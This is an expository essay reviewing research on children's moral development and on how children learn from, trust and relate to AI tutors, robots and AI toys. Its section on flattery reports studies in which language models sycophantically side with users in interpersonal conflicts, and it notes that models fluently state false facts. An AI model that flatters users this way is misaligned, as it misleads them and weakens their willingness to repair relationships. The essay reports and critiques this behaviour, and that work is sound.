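Warmth doesn't seem to matter equally for every child. Kochanska and Aksan report that gentle discipline predicted good conduct mainly in timid children, probably because even a mild rebuke makes them uneasy. In bold children, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted good conduct better. If warmth causes the good conduct, bold children have the most to lose when the adults close to them have less time for them, because calm explanation alone has less effect on these children.

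All of this evidence is correlational, and parents influence their children through genes as well as upbringing. A warm, easygoing mother may also have passed on the temperament that makes her daughter cooperative. Experiments can rule out this genetic explanation, but the existing ones are short. Kochanska and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Parpal and Maccoby in which a brief period of responsiveness from mothers made their children more willing to comply.

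In a longer experiment with low-income families, *Promoting Toddlers' Positive Social-Emotional Outcomes in Low-Income Families* (Kochanska, Kim and colleagues, 2013) found that toddlers whose mothers did more child-centred play became more cooperative, whereas the total time spent playing each day made no difference. This suggests that the quality of contact matters more than the hours. However, the mothers largely determined how much of this play their children got. Married mothers and mothers with fewer children provided more of it, and their families may have differed in other ways.

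### A mentor by lot in Bonn and Cologne

The most direct causal evidence comes from Baloo and You, a German mentoring programme that pairs primary-school children with volunteers aged 18 to 30, most of them university students. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of the programme with children who were almost eight on average when it began.

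In 2011 the researchers wrote to families in Bonn and Cologne. From those who were interested, they chose children whose parents had a low income, had not qualified for university, or were single. They randomly selected 212 of the 590 eligible children to be offered a mentor, and the other 378 formed the control group. They also interviewed 122 children from better-off families for comparison.

Each mentor spent about one afternoon a week with one child. The pairs cooked, went to the zoo, played football or just talked, and the programme did not focus on schoolwork. Paid coordinators read the mentors' weekly online diaries and gave them advice. About a quarter of the selected children never got a mentor, mostly because there were too few. The others met their mentors 23 times on average over nine months, for around 92 hours in total.

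Kosse and colleagues combined three measures of "prosociality". In three games, children divided stars, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they would never meet. The children also rated their agreement with statements such as "One can trust other people", and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful they were. The interviewers didn't know which children had been offered mentors, and the mentors couldn't coach the children because they didn't know what the researchers were measuring.

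The children offered a mentor scored 0.27 SD higher than the control group soon after the programme ended, and 0.22 SD higher two years later. For those who actually got a mentor, the estimated initial effect was 0.40 SD. Without mentoring, the poorer children scored 0.23 SD below the better-off ones, so the programme roughly closed the gap.

The effect varied across the parts of the combined score. In an earlier version of the paper, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2017) report effects of 0.20 SD on sharing, 0.24 SD on trust and 0.11 SD on the mothers' ratings, the last of which could easily be due to chance. Children gave away 39 percent of their stars on average, and an effect of 0.20 SD adds only about 3 percentage points, or a fifth of a star for a child with six to divide. The effect on trust was the largest, but trust is arguably not a moral quality, since a child can think well of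 strangers without doing anything for them.

Children without mentors also became more prosocial. Over the two years after the programme, scores rose in all three groups, by an average of 0.44 SD, twice the effect that mentoring still had by then. So children can develop morally without a mentor of this kind, although the control group still had parents, teachers and friends.

Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the mentors' effect to the children's contact with someone more prosocial than their mothers, and another 20 percent to more time spent on close interaction, such as conversation and board games. The version published in 2020 keeps both explanations. However, the percentages depend on assumptions that the trial could not test, because it assigned children to mentors at random but did not separately vary how prosocial the mentors were and how much they interacted with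 the children.

The first percentage also depends on how the researchers measured kindness in adults. In the 2017 version, mentors scored about a third of a standard deviation above the poorer mothers. The 2018 version added everyday altruistic activities to the measure and reported a gap of more than one standard deviation. Students who volunteer as mentors will tend to score well on that measure, and a single mother with a job and an eight-year-old may have less time for such activities.

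Mentors and mothers hardly differed in patience or willingness to take risks, and mentoring changed neither in the children. This also fits the idea that children copied their mentors, but the result would be the same if children became kinder simply because someone was kind to them, without imitating them.

The trial implies a larger effect per hour with an adult than the American trials do. If 92 hours produce a gain of 0.40 SD, the 24 hours a year that a twelve-year-old might lose with her maths teacher would mean a loss of 0.10 SD, compared with 0.02 SD on the earlier estimate. An average child would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Like the earlier figure, this is probably too high for a teacher who has a whole class, and the fivefold difference mostly shows how uncertain such estimates are.

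### Honesty four years later

Abeler, Falk and Kosse (2021), in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, tested the same children's honesty about four years after the mentoring ended, when they were twelve and a half on average. Each child silently predicted the roll of a die, rolled it out of the interviewer's sight, and reported whether the prediction was right, so nobody could tell whether a child was lying. A child who said yes received €2.50, more than half the average weekly pocket money.

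The researchers could still estimate how many children lied. If every child had reported honestly, about one in six (16.7 percent) would have reported a correct prediction. In the control group, 64.7 percent did. Assuming that the children who guessed correctly told the truth, the other 48 percent of the group lied, which is 58 percent of the 83.3 percent who guessed wrong. Among the children offered a mentor, 53.5 percent reported a correct prediction, so by the same calculation 44 percent of those who guessed wrong lied.

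This comes close to testing internalisation, because the children could gain money by lying and had nothing to fear. It is also impressive that a few dozen afternoons at age eight had a detectable effect at twelve. But the evidence is not overwhelming. The researchers tested only 394 of the original 590 children, though the two groups lost similar shares. The raw difference of 11.2 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but it shrank to 9.6 points when the researchers added all their controls, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. They also had no die rolls from before the programme for comparison, and children who had met their mentors more often were not reliably more honest.

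The mentoring had a larger effect on children whose mothers reported less warm parenting. In the control group, children who received less warmth at home lied more, but among those offered a mentor, warmth at home made almost no difference to lying. Abeler and colleagues conclude that a mentor can partly substitute for what a parent doesn't provide. If they are right, losing a teacher's attention would most harm children who get little warmth at home. An AI tutor may also look most attractive for these children, since nobody else is helping them with their homework.

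### The objection from twins

In *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), the American psychology writer Judith Rich Harris argued that parents have little lasting effect on their children's personalities beyond the genes they pass on, and that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from other children. She pointed out that immigrants' children usually end up with the accent of their classmates.

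Much of her evidence came from behavioural genetics, which estimates how much of the difference between people comes from their genes and how much from their surroundings. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are much more alike than fraternal twins, genes probably explain the extra similarity.

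In a hypothetical study, identical twins' scores for kindness correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.35. The standard method doubles the difference to estimate how much of the variation is due to genes, which gives 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50, or 50 percent. Shared upbringing accounts for the rest of the identical twins' similarity, 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, or 10 percent of the variation. The remaining 40 percent comes from experiences that twins don't share and from measurement error.

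Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) used parents' ratings of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins to estimate how much genes and shared upbringing contribute to differences in prosocial behavior. Between ages two and seven, the share of variation attributed to shared upbringing fell from 47 to 3 percent, while the share attributed to genes rose from 32 to 61 percent.

These figures seriously weaken the correlational evidence, including Kochanska's. They weaken the evidence from the German trial much less, because random assignment made the two groups genetically similar on average.

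A low figure for shared upbringing also doesn't rule out adult influence, because it measures only what makes children in the same home alike. If a mentor meets only one of two twins, that counts as an experience they don't share. So does a teacher's particular interest in one of them, of the kind Mrs. Sehgal took in the young Mishra.

Estimates from twin studies also reflect only the differences between the homes that children actually have. If all parents were equally affectionate, affection would explain none of the variation in kindness, even if no child could become kind without it. So they can't be used to predict what will happen when a school replaces teachers with software, because very few of the children studied had lived through such a change.

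### When lessons and mentors fail

Schools have tried to teach character directly, with mixed results. In the Social and Character Development trials, which the US government funded in the 2000s, seven research teams each tested a programme for primary schools. They randomly assigned 84 schools to run one of the programmes or carry on as usual, and followed pupils from third to fifth grade, roughly ages eight to eleven. On average, the programmes did not improve children's behaviour, social skills or marks. Kosse and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and mention other school programmes that made pupils more patient or helped them function at school.

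A mentor might succeed where a lesson fails for two reasons. If Turiel and Smetana are right, a lesson on why hitting is wrong repeats what eight-year-olds have known since they were about four. They may lack the wish to act on it, which Kochanska traces to a relationship. A mentor can also respond to what one child did that afternoon, whereas a lesson for 25 children has to use invented cases.

The trials don't establish that this is the reason, because nobody has compared the two approaches in the same children. Many of the American control schools were already teaching character in some form, so the new programmes had less to add, whereas the German control children had no mentor. The trials also used different measures. The American researchers relied on questionnaires that children, parents and teachers filled in. On the German trial's closest equivalent, the mothers' ratings, the effect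 of mentoring was also too small to distinguish from chance. The American researchers might have found an effect if they had used games with stars and dice.

Personal mentoring can also have bad results. In the Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, researchers matched about 500 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. Over about five years on average, the counsellors befriended the boys, visited their families and arranged tutoring and summer camps. When the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men 30 years later, most of the mentored men she asked said the programme had helped them. But on several measures, including repeated offending and signs of alcoholism, the mentored group had done worse than the men who had no counsellor.

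McCord and her colleagues later found that most of the harm was among boys who went to the summer camps more than once. They suspected the boys had encouraged each other's bad behaviour there. Nobody had assigned the boys to camps at random, so this remains a guess. But the trial is good evidence that an adult's sustained attention doesn't guarantee a good result, and that people who feel helped may be mistaken.

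### Which ingredients have causal support

The German trial supports the claim that time with an extra adult can improve children's moral behaviour. But the mentoring combined a friendly young adult, outings, conversation and a regular appointment, and the trial doesn't show which of these caused the improvement. It also compared having a mentor with not having one, so it can't show whether a machine could have produced some of the same benefit.

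The evidence for single ingredients of moral learning comes mostly from short experiments. Bandura's showed that children copy a model within minutes, even one on film, but not that a good example has a lasting effect on their values. *Toddlers' Responsive Imitation Predicts Preschool-Age Conscience* comes closer, but it reports only a correlation between toddlers' imitation of their mothers at 14 and 22 months and their conscience at 33 and 45 months. The toddlers' eagerness to imitate may come from a warm bond, in which case a model they were less attached to would have less influence.

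Explaining rules to children has similar support. From the 1960s onwards, the psychologist Ross Parke and others ran experiments in which an adult told children not to touch certain toys and then left the room. Children who had heard a reason for the rule tended to follow it better. The children barely knew the adult, which is some reason to think a machine's explanations could work too. Hoffman's larger claim, that years of such explanations build a conscience, rests on correlations.

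In the short experiments on warmth, mothers' responsiveness affected children's obedience, but a child can obey without having internalised anything. The honesty results are more suggestive, because mentoring helped most where mothers were less warm. But the researchers didn't vary the mentors' warmth, so other things the mentors provided could explain the benefit.

Accountability means that a child expects to answer to someone for what she does. Its role in moral development is still mostly theoretical. Aristotle's and Hoffman's accounts both require an adult who notices how a child behaves, but none of these trials varied accountability separately. A mentor might ask Sam the following week whether he apologised to Ali. An AI tutor with memory could ask too, though Sam might find it easier to close the laptop than to walk away from someone he likes.

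There is surprisingly good evidence that children influence one another's moral values. When Delhi required its elite private schools to admit poor pupils, the economist Gautam Rao compared rich pupils who had poor classmates with rich pupils who did not. Those with poor classmates became more generous and discriminated less against poor children. Some of his evidence came from study groups that schools assigned by alphabetical order, so pupils had not chosen their partners. An AI tutor that replaces group work could therefore deprive a child of some of her moral education even if she sees her teachers as much as before.

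## Do children learn from and trust a machine as they do a person?

If Hoffman was right that children heed explanations partly because they want approval, the same explanation may influence Sam less when it comes from an AI tutor than when it comes from his teacher. How much of a mentor's work a machine can do depends partly on how children respond to what it tells them.

Psychologists use the term "epistemic trust" for a person's willingness to accept what someone tells her as true and as meant for her. Children need a lot of it because they can't check for themselves that germs exist or that the Earth is round. A child can believe something without taking it as meant for her. For example, she may believe a traffic report on the radio but not think it concerns her, and she will probably soon forget it. Researchers mostly study belief by letting children choose between two people who disagree.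 Comparisons of live teachers with recordings are better evidence of whether a child feels addressed.

### Whom preschoolers believe

The standard test of belief comes from *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005), by the psychologists Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris. A child watches two people name things she already knows, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. Both then give different made-up names to an object she has never seen. She can't know the answer, so the name she chooses shows whom she trusts. Four-year-olds preferred the person who had been right, but three-year-olds did not. Other researchers later found that three-year-olds can also favor the accurate person if the test is slightly easier.

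Those informants were strangers, but children do much of their learning from people they know. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, showed 61 children, aged three to five, films of two teachers, one from the child's own preschool and one from elsewhere. One teacher might call a rubber squeegee a "snegg" while the other called it a "hoon". At first, children of all ages tended to believe the teacher they knew. The children then watched one teacher misname four everyday objects, for example by calling a brush a plate, before both teachers went back to naming strange objects.

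The three-year-olds mostly kept trusting their own teacher, whether or not she had named the brush correctly. They knew when she was wrong, since all of them gave the right names when asked. Four-year-olds no longer preferred her if she had been wrong, and five-year-olds lost even more trust in her.

Corriveau and Harris also had the teachers rate how close they were to each child, and the ratings did not predict whom the child turned to. The experiment had only 41 children, too few to rule out a modest link, but the result is weak evidence against the idea that children learn facts best from the adults they are closest to. At this age, seeing a teacher every day may be enough for a child to learn from that teacher.

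Kindness matters less as children get older. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, pooled 88 experiments with three- to six-year-olds. Children favoured people who knew more and people who were nicer. When the person who knew more was unpleasant, children of four and over usually still preferred her, but three-year-olds showed no preference. Young children also expect nice people to be clever, according to Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018). A three-year-old might therefore believe an AI tutor with a cheerful voice before it has given any correct answers.

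Confidence can mislead children too. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers sided with the more confident of two speakers 59 percent of the time when they knew nothing else about the speakers. The figure fell to about 40 percent when they had heard the confident speaker make mistakes about familiar animals. But a child who asks an AI tutor about fractions will rarely catch its mistakes, because she doesn't know the answer and a language model often sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

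### What a live teacher adds

In their first year, babies gradually lose the ability to tell apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. In 2003 the American psychologist Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested whether contact with another language could reverse the loss by giving nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes 12 sessions of Mandarin. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, infants who met the Mandarin speakers in person could tell the Mandarin sounds apart afterwards, but those who had the same sessions on video or as sound alone could not.

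Kuhl later suggested that the social brain acts as a gate for language learning. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* explains that, in her view, a partner directs the infant's attention and provides the right information at the right moment. Some early learning happens without a partner. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing* mentions infants who became better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos.

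Unlike a recording, a live speaker is a person in the room who can respond to a child, for example by naming the toy cat a baby is looking at. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes a 2014 study in which Sarah Roseberry and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of responding. They taught children aged 24 to 30 months invented verbs such as "meeping", which meant turning a toy in a certain way. Some children met the experimenter in person, others talked with her over video chat, and the rest watched a recording of her video chat with another child. The children learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from the recording. Both video groups saw the same woman on a screen, so the difference was probably that she responded to the children in the video chat.

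An AI tutor can respond too, so part of the apparent human advantage in Kuhl's experiment may be one that a machine can share. But the woman on the video chat was still a person, and the finding may not be robust. *Let's Chat* varied separately whether the speaker was in the room and whether she responded, and found that a responsive speaker on a screen was not enough for toddlers to learn a new word. For children this young, a person's physical presence may add something that responding doesn't.

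### Stories read by a smart speaker

Ying Xu, an education researcher, has compared machines with adults more directly. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 90 children aged three to six to read a story with either a smart speaker or an adult. The speaker read the story aloud and stopped nine times to ask a question. Software sorted each answer into one of a few categories and chose a suitable reply.

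The smart speaker's questions helped children understand the story as much as the adult's did. But children said more to the adult, used a wider range of words and kept closer to the topic. These differences were larger for harder questions, which asked them to infer or predict something. The children were easier to understand when they talked to the speaker, perhaps because they expected it to mishear them.

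A second experiment, *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022), separated the effect of the questions from the effect of who asked them. It randomly assigned 117 children to hear a story from an adult or a machine, with or without questions. The questions improved comprehension, and the machine's questions had benefits similar to the adult's. *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues) used the same design with 148 children from poorer families in Beijing and found that a chatbot's support was comparable to a person's. The gain in comprehension went to children whose language was already strong.

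These experiments are good evidence against the strict irreplaceability claim, which says that a machine can't supply any of what an adult does. Children understood a story they had just heard equally well whether a fairly crude machine or an adult read it to them. But being read to also gives a child practice in talking, and Xu's first experiment suggests that she gets more of it with an adult. Neither of Xu's experiments compared the machine with the child's own parent, who can point out that the dog in the story behaves like Grandma's.

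### Robots with a "mind" or a "heart"

Young children seem to judge machines by their accuracy, sometimes more strictly than they judge people. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, tested 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of four. Each child dealt with a person, a robot or a voice assistant that had been either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted accurate machines and distrusted inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted people even after mistakes. This seems to conflict with the finding that American four-year-olds trusted their own teacher less after the teacher called a brush a plate, though the two tests differed in other ways. If this finding about machines holds up, young children's trust in a voice assistant is better founded than their trust in an adult who keeps making mistakes.

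School-age children also consider what kind of thing the machine is. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 287 children aged six to nine pictures of robots that differed only in colour. They told the children that one robot could remember things and make choices (a "mind"), another could feel love and know what is nice or mean (a "heart"), and a third could get hungry or tired (a "body"). The first two of their three studies also included a fourth robot with none of these abilities.

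In the second study, children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The robot with a mind averaged 2.0, the one with a heart 1.6, and the one with no mind, heart or body 1.0. Children thought the robot with a heart was the nicest, but they were more eager to learn from the one with a mind. In the third study, a robot with a mind and a robot with a heart gave different names for an unfamiliar object. From about age seven and a half, children chose the name given by the robot with a mind at least 63 percent of the time.

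Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi also tried to measure moral influence by telling children that each robot had given some stickers, toys or cookies to a box for children who had none, then asking whose example they would follow. Children were no more likely to follow the robot with a heart than the one with a mind. But the children didn't know how much either robot had given, so their choice may tell us little about how much more generous a robot could make a child. The study showed more clearly that a few sentences about a robot's abilities changed how much children wanted to learn from it. Developers should therefore be careful about what a tutor tells children about itself, and some people would even stop it from saying "I".

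Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*, compared a robot with a woman in person. Sixty-two French children aged three to six pointed to body parts, copied sequences of touches, and recognised emotions from postures. There was no reliable overall difference between robot and human on any task. Older children did better than younger ones at copying sequences, however, and the gap was wider with the human demonstrator.

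The comparison favoured the robot. The woman wore a face mask because of Covid, stayed as neutral as she could, and gave no encouragement or feedback. The robot played recordings of a woman's voice while an experimenter controlled it from a tablet. With so few children, the study had only a 29 percent chance of detecting a small difference. Most tasks also measured what children could already do, such as finding their own elbow. The study therefore shows that preschoolers can follow a robot's instructions about as well as a very reserved adult's, but not that they learn as much from the robot.

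### Wrong answers and moral regard

A child may go along with a machine even when she can see that it is wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many people repeated it. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues replaced the actors with three small humanoid robots. Adults resisted the robots, though they gave in to a group of people. Children aged seven to nine got 87 percent of answers right alone but only 75 percent with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

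The fall of 12 percentage points that Vollmer and colleagues found is about one extra mistake in every eight answers, on a task that children find easy. A pupil who is unsure about fractions might give in more readily. But an AI tutor is usually alone, and three robots that agree may put more pressure on a child than one would. The study didn't test the children with a group of people, so its results don't show whether robots influence children more than classmates would.

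Trusting what a machine says is different from thinking it deserves good treatment. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children and teenagers, aged nine, twelve and fifteen, spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which people secretly controlled. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in a game and put it in a closet, although it objected. Most participants said in interviews that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend, and deserved fair treatment. They also thought people could buy and sell it. Fifteen-year-olds credited it with less of a mind and less moral standing than the younger children did.

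*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies in which adults dealt with either a person or a machine that performed equally well. Adults trusted the machines about as much as the people, but were much less helpful and generous towards the machines, by 0.65 SD. If both groups follow a bell curve, the average adult dealing with a machine was about as helpful and generous as someone at the 26th percentile among those dealing with a person.

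If children come to resemble these adults, they may readily believe what an AI tutor tells them about fractions but care little what it thinks of them. On Hoffman's account, the tutor would then have little moral influence on them. But Kahn's results with younger participants suggest that many children care about a robot, at least for 15 minutes, and emotional bonds with chatbots and toys may last much longer.

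### One tutor with two labels

Comparisons of human and machine tutors usually don't separate the effect of what the tutor does from the effect of what the learner thinks the tutor is. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) separated the two. The researchers told 27 students that they would have one session with a human tutor and one with an AI, both by text chat. In fact, the same person tutored each student in both sessions, following the same guidelines. The students practised explaining in plain English what short computer programs do.

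The students rated their sense of competence the same in both sessions, with a median of 10 out of 12. They felt more connected to the tutor when they thought it was human, rating their connection 19 out of 24 compared with 16. That difference could be due to chance after adjusting for the researchers' four comparisons. But the interviews also suggest a weaker connection with the AI, since eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. One barely noticed the AI's greeting but responded to the human's.

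Some students tried harder because they thought a person was there, which is a modest sign of the accountability a mentor might provide. But five students felt more pressure or anxiety when they thought they were working with a person, and one said an AI wouldn't judge mistakes. A child ashamed of being behind in mathematics might ask a machine questions she would never ask her teacher.

The participants were 18- and 19-year-old computing students, who may think about AI differently from young children. Vu and colleagues didn't check whether the students believed the labels, and several remarked that the "human" sounded like an AI. If some didn't believe the labels, the study may understate their effect. The researcher who did the tutoring also analysed the interviews, which could have biased the analysis.

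Still, the study bears on whether a machine's message home could have meant as much to Mishra as Mrs. Sehgal's did. Vu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some students discounted praise they thought came from a computer because they assumed it praised everyone alike. Developers can improve a tutor's wording, but that may not solve this problem if students care who chose the words.

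### What language models change

Much of this research is older than ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Kuhl, Roseberry, Kahn and Vollmer did their experiments before then, and Xu collected data for her second reading experiment in 2019. The newer studies don't necessarily test language models either. The study of robots with minds and hearts used pictures, the robot in France played recordings, and the "AI" tutor in the labelling study was a person. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, so their review mostly covers older machines.

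Unlike Xu's smart speaker, current models can follow up on unexpected answers. Children might therefore talk more fully to a modern tutor, and the adult's advantage in conversation may have shrunk. But a language model can also invent false facts and state them fluently, which a speaker limited to prepared replies can't do. Older experiments may underestimate both how much children can learn from a machine and how badly it can mislead them.

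The newer work adds evidence that a child's beliefs about a machine's mind affect how much she wants to learn from it, and a student may welcome encouragement less if he believes nobody is behind it. Better models may not change this, because these beliefs don't depend only on how well the machine teaches, though they could shift as children grow up with AI.

### What a machine can convey at each age

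Babies and toddlers stand to lose the most when a machine replaces a person, because they learn language much better from live contact. Even when recordings help, an adult's involvement may be part of the reason. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing* cites research in which infants learned words from educational videos only when a parent joined in. At this age, the greater danger is that parents, rather than children, trust the machine too much and assume that a baby who is watching is also learning.

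Children aged three to five can learn new words and follow stories with a machine's help, and they can stop trusting a machine that makes obvious mistakes. But an AI tutor's mistakes will usually be closer to the truth, and young children struggle to judge those. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* reports four studies with 374 children aged four to seven, in which two informants both made mistakes but one was closer to the truth. Four-year-olds did no better than chance at identifying the more accurate informant. They may therefore trust an AI tutor too much when its mistakes are subtle, so an adult needs to check what it teaches them.

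By seven, the children in those studies identified the better informant 88 percent of the time but accepted its answers to new questions only 59 percent of the time. A machine can teach children of this age facts and procedures, though they may trust it too little when it is right and, as in Vollmer's study with robots, too much when it is plainly wrong. They are also starting to treat different kinds of advice differently. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi cite earlier studies in which children preferred technology for facts but not for personal, emotional or moral questions. If that is still true, an AI tutor can take over much of a teacher's explaining more easily than her moral guidance.

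Researchers have less evidence about older children and teenagers, and eleven-year-old Maya falls between the groups they have studied most. She can probably learn how to multiply out a bracket from an AI tutor as well as from a person. If she is like the computing students, she may also doubt, rightly, that it cares about her. That doubt could lead her to dismiss useful feedback on her algebra. When the tutor tells her that she solved an equation without help, she may think a chatbot says that sort of thing to everyone. She could believe the same comment from her father, provided he had looked at the equation.

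## What might a child learn about other people from a tutor that never tires or objects?

Maya may not care what an AI tutor thinks of her, but she could still pick up habits from talking to it. Suppose she uses one every school day. She can interrupt it, call it stupid, or walk off mid-explanation, and the next day it greets her as cheerfully as ever. If she treated her friend Leila like that, Leila would be hurt, and Maya would have to apologise or lose a friend. Some researchers worry that children who talk a lot to such undemanding partners will get worse at dealing with people.

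### How an easy partner could make people seem difficult

One argument is that a child used to an undemanding chatbot will come to expect the same easy treatment from people, or find them hard work by comparison. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, points out that chatbots have no bad moods, conflicts or competing demands. Many are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with their users or flatter them. A child talking to one seldom has to wait her turn, hear that she is being unfair, or make up after a quarrel. In *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, the paediatricians Çeri and Yılmaz (2026) argue that if AI replaces human company, she may get less practice in reading social cues, seeing another person's side and controlling her feelings.

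If Maya sees Leila as much as before, she gets just as much practice in making up, so only her expectations of people could change. Children have also always had undemanding company, such as dolls, dogs and indulgent grandparents, and few of them expect a teacher to be as undemanding. Çeri and Yılmaz cite research in which primary-school children did not fully equate AI agents with people. Still, children may be more likely to carry over expectations from a chatbot than from a dog, because a chatbot talks like a person.

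An AI tutor points out every mistake in Maya's algebra, so she gets used to being corrected. But the tutor loses nothing if she ignores it, so working with it gives her no practice in the bargaining between equals that Piaget valued.

### Flattery and quarrels

There is good evidence that language models flatter people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For every post, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer that he or she was not at fault in 51 percent of cases. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may flatter less.

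Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people by asking 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI over eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned a model that took their side, and the rest got one that didn't. Those with the flattering model felt more in the right afterwards and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends, a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. When another 804 people read about invented quarrels, flattery reduced that willingness by 28 percent. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect.

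The researchers measured only what people intended to do, so the experiment doesn't show how many fewer apologies they actually made. Both groups also talked to an AI, so the harm can be attributed to flattery but not to AI itself. If a model prompted Maya to consider how Leila felt, it would be using something close to Hoffman's induction, and might make her more likely to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the last step of the argument. Its five studies had 3,075 participants in total and included a three-week study of a sample chosen to match the American population. Over the three weeks, people who talked with a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-life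 interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, although they did not think its advice was better.

This is fairly direct evidence that an easy partner can make other people seem disappointing. But it concerns personal advice rather than tutoring, and the general public rather than children. People may also rate their friends a little lower but treat them just as well. The effect on children could be larger, since they are still learning what to expect of a friend, or smaller, since they have to spend all day with their classmates whether or not they find them satisfying.

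### Young children and AI toys

Most research on AI and young children concerns toys designed as companions. In March 2026, researchers at Cambridge's Faculty of Education published a study of Gabbo, a soft toy that converses using generative AI. They filmed 14 children playing with it at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The project concerns children up to age five.

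The children were often affectionate with Gabbo. They hugged and kissed it and told it they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautions that this may only show how vivid children's imaginations are. Gabbo often responded poorly. It kept talking when interrupted and mistook parents' voices for the child's. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines.

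Several children became visibly frustrated with Gabbo, which was hardly the smooth, agreeable partner that the argument describes. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) similarly reports that eight children at the University of Washington were at first curious about AI toys and later frustrated and hostile. This kind of frustration probably teaches little, because a three-year-old can't do much about bad speech recognition, whereas Maya can find out why Leila is upset and put it right. As the technology improves, the toys will frustrate children less and come closer to the agreeable partner that people worry about.

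Goodacre's more immediate concern is that a child may tell a toy about her feelings instead of telling an adult. When a three-year-old told Gabbo about feeling sad, the toy misheard, said it was "a happy little bot" and changed the subject. A parent would probably have asked what was wrong. The Cambridge researchers recommend keeping such toys in shared family rooms, where an adult can hear.

Gabbo was also bad at pretending. When offered an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it. Pretend play may matter for social development because children who play shops together have to agree on who is the shopkeeper. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Namvarpour et al., 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 34 studies that links pretend play with social competence, but notes that other researchers doubt whether the play is the cause. Brookings' *Why AI toys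 shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers the rule that a good toy is 90 percent kid and 10 percent toy. A toy that pretended well might break this rule more than Gabbo does, by inventing the game for the child.

The Cambridge study is good evidence about how one toy behaves with young children. It can't show what children learn from the toy, because each child was using it for the first time and there was no comparison group.

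### Students who turn to AI for comfort

Older children mostly meet AI through general chatbots, and many use them for more than homework. Two large surveys of schoolchildren have found that those who turn to AI for emotional support report worse mental health, a link Langreo (2026) covers for the American newspaper Education Week in *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*. Both surveys included questions about emotional uses of AI in general, so their findings are more relevant to AI companions than to tutors.

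The Jed Foundation (2026), an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. Students who used AI in these ways tended to be lonelier and to have poorer mental health and more of a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. All the schools were enrolled in the foundation's programmes, so they may not be typical.

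The other survey covered 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages nine to eighteen. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 21 percent had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships. Of these students, 57.7 percent had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2 percent of the others, so the problems were 98 percent more common among those who had asked. This difference fell to 26 percent after the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, students' sense that they matter to others, and their use of AI for schoolwork.

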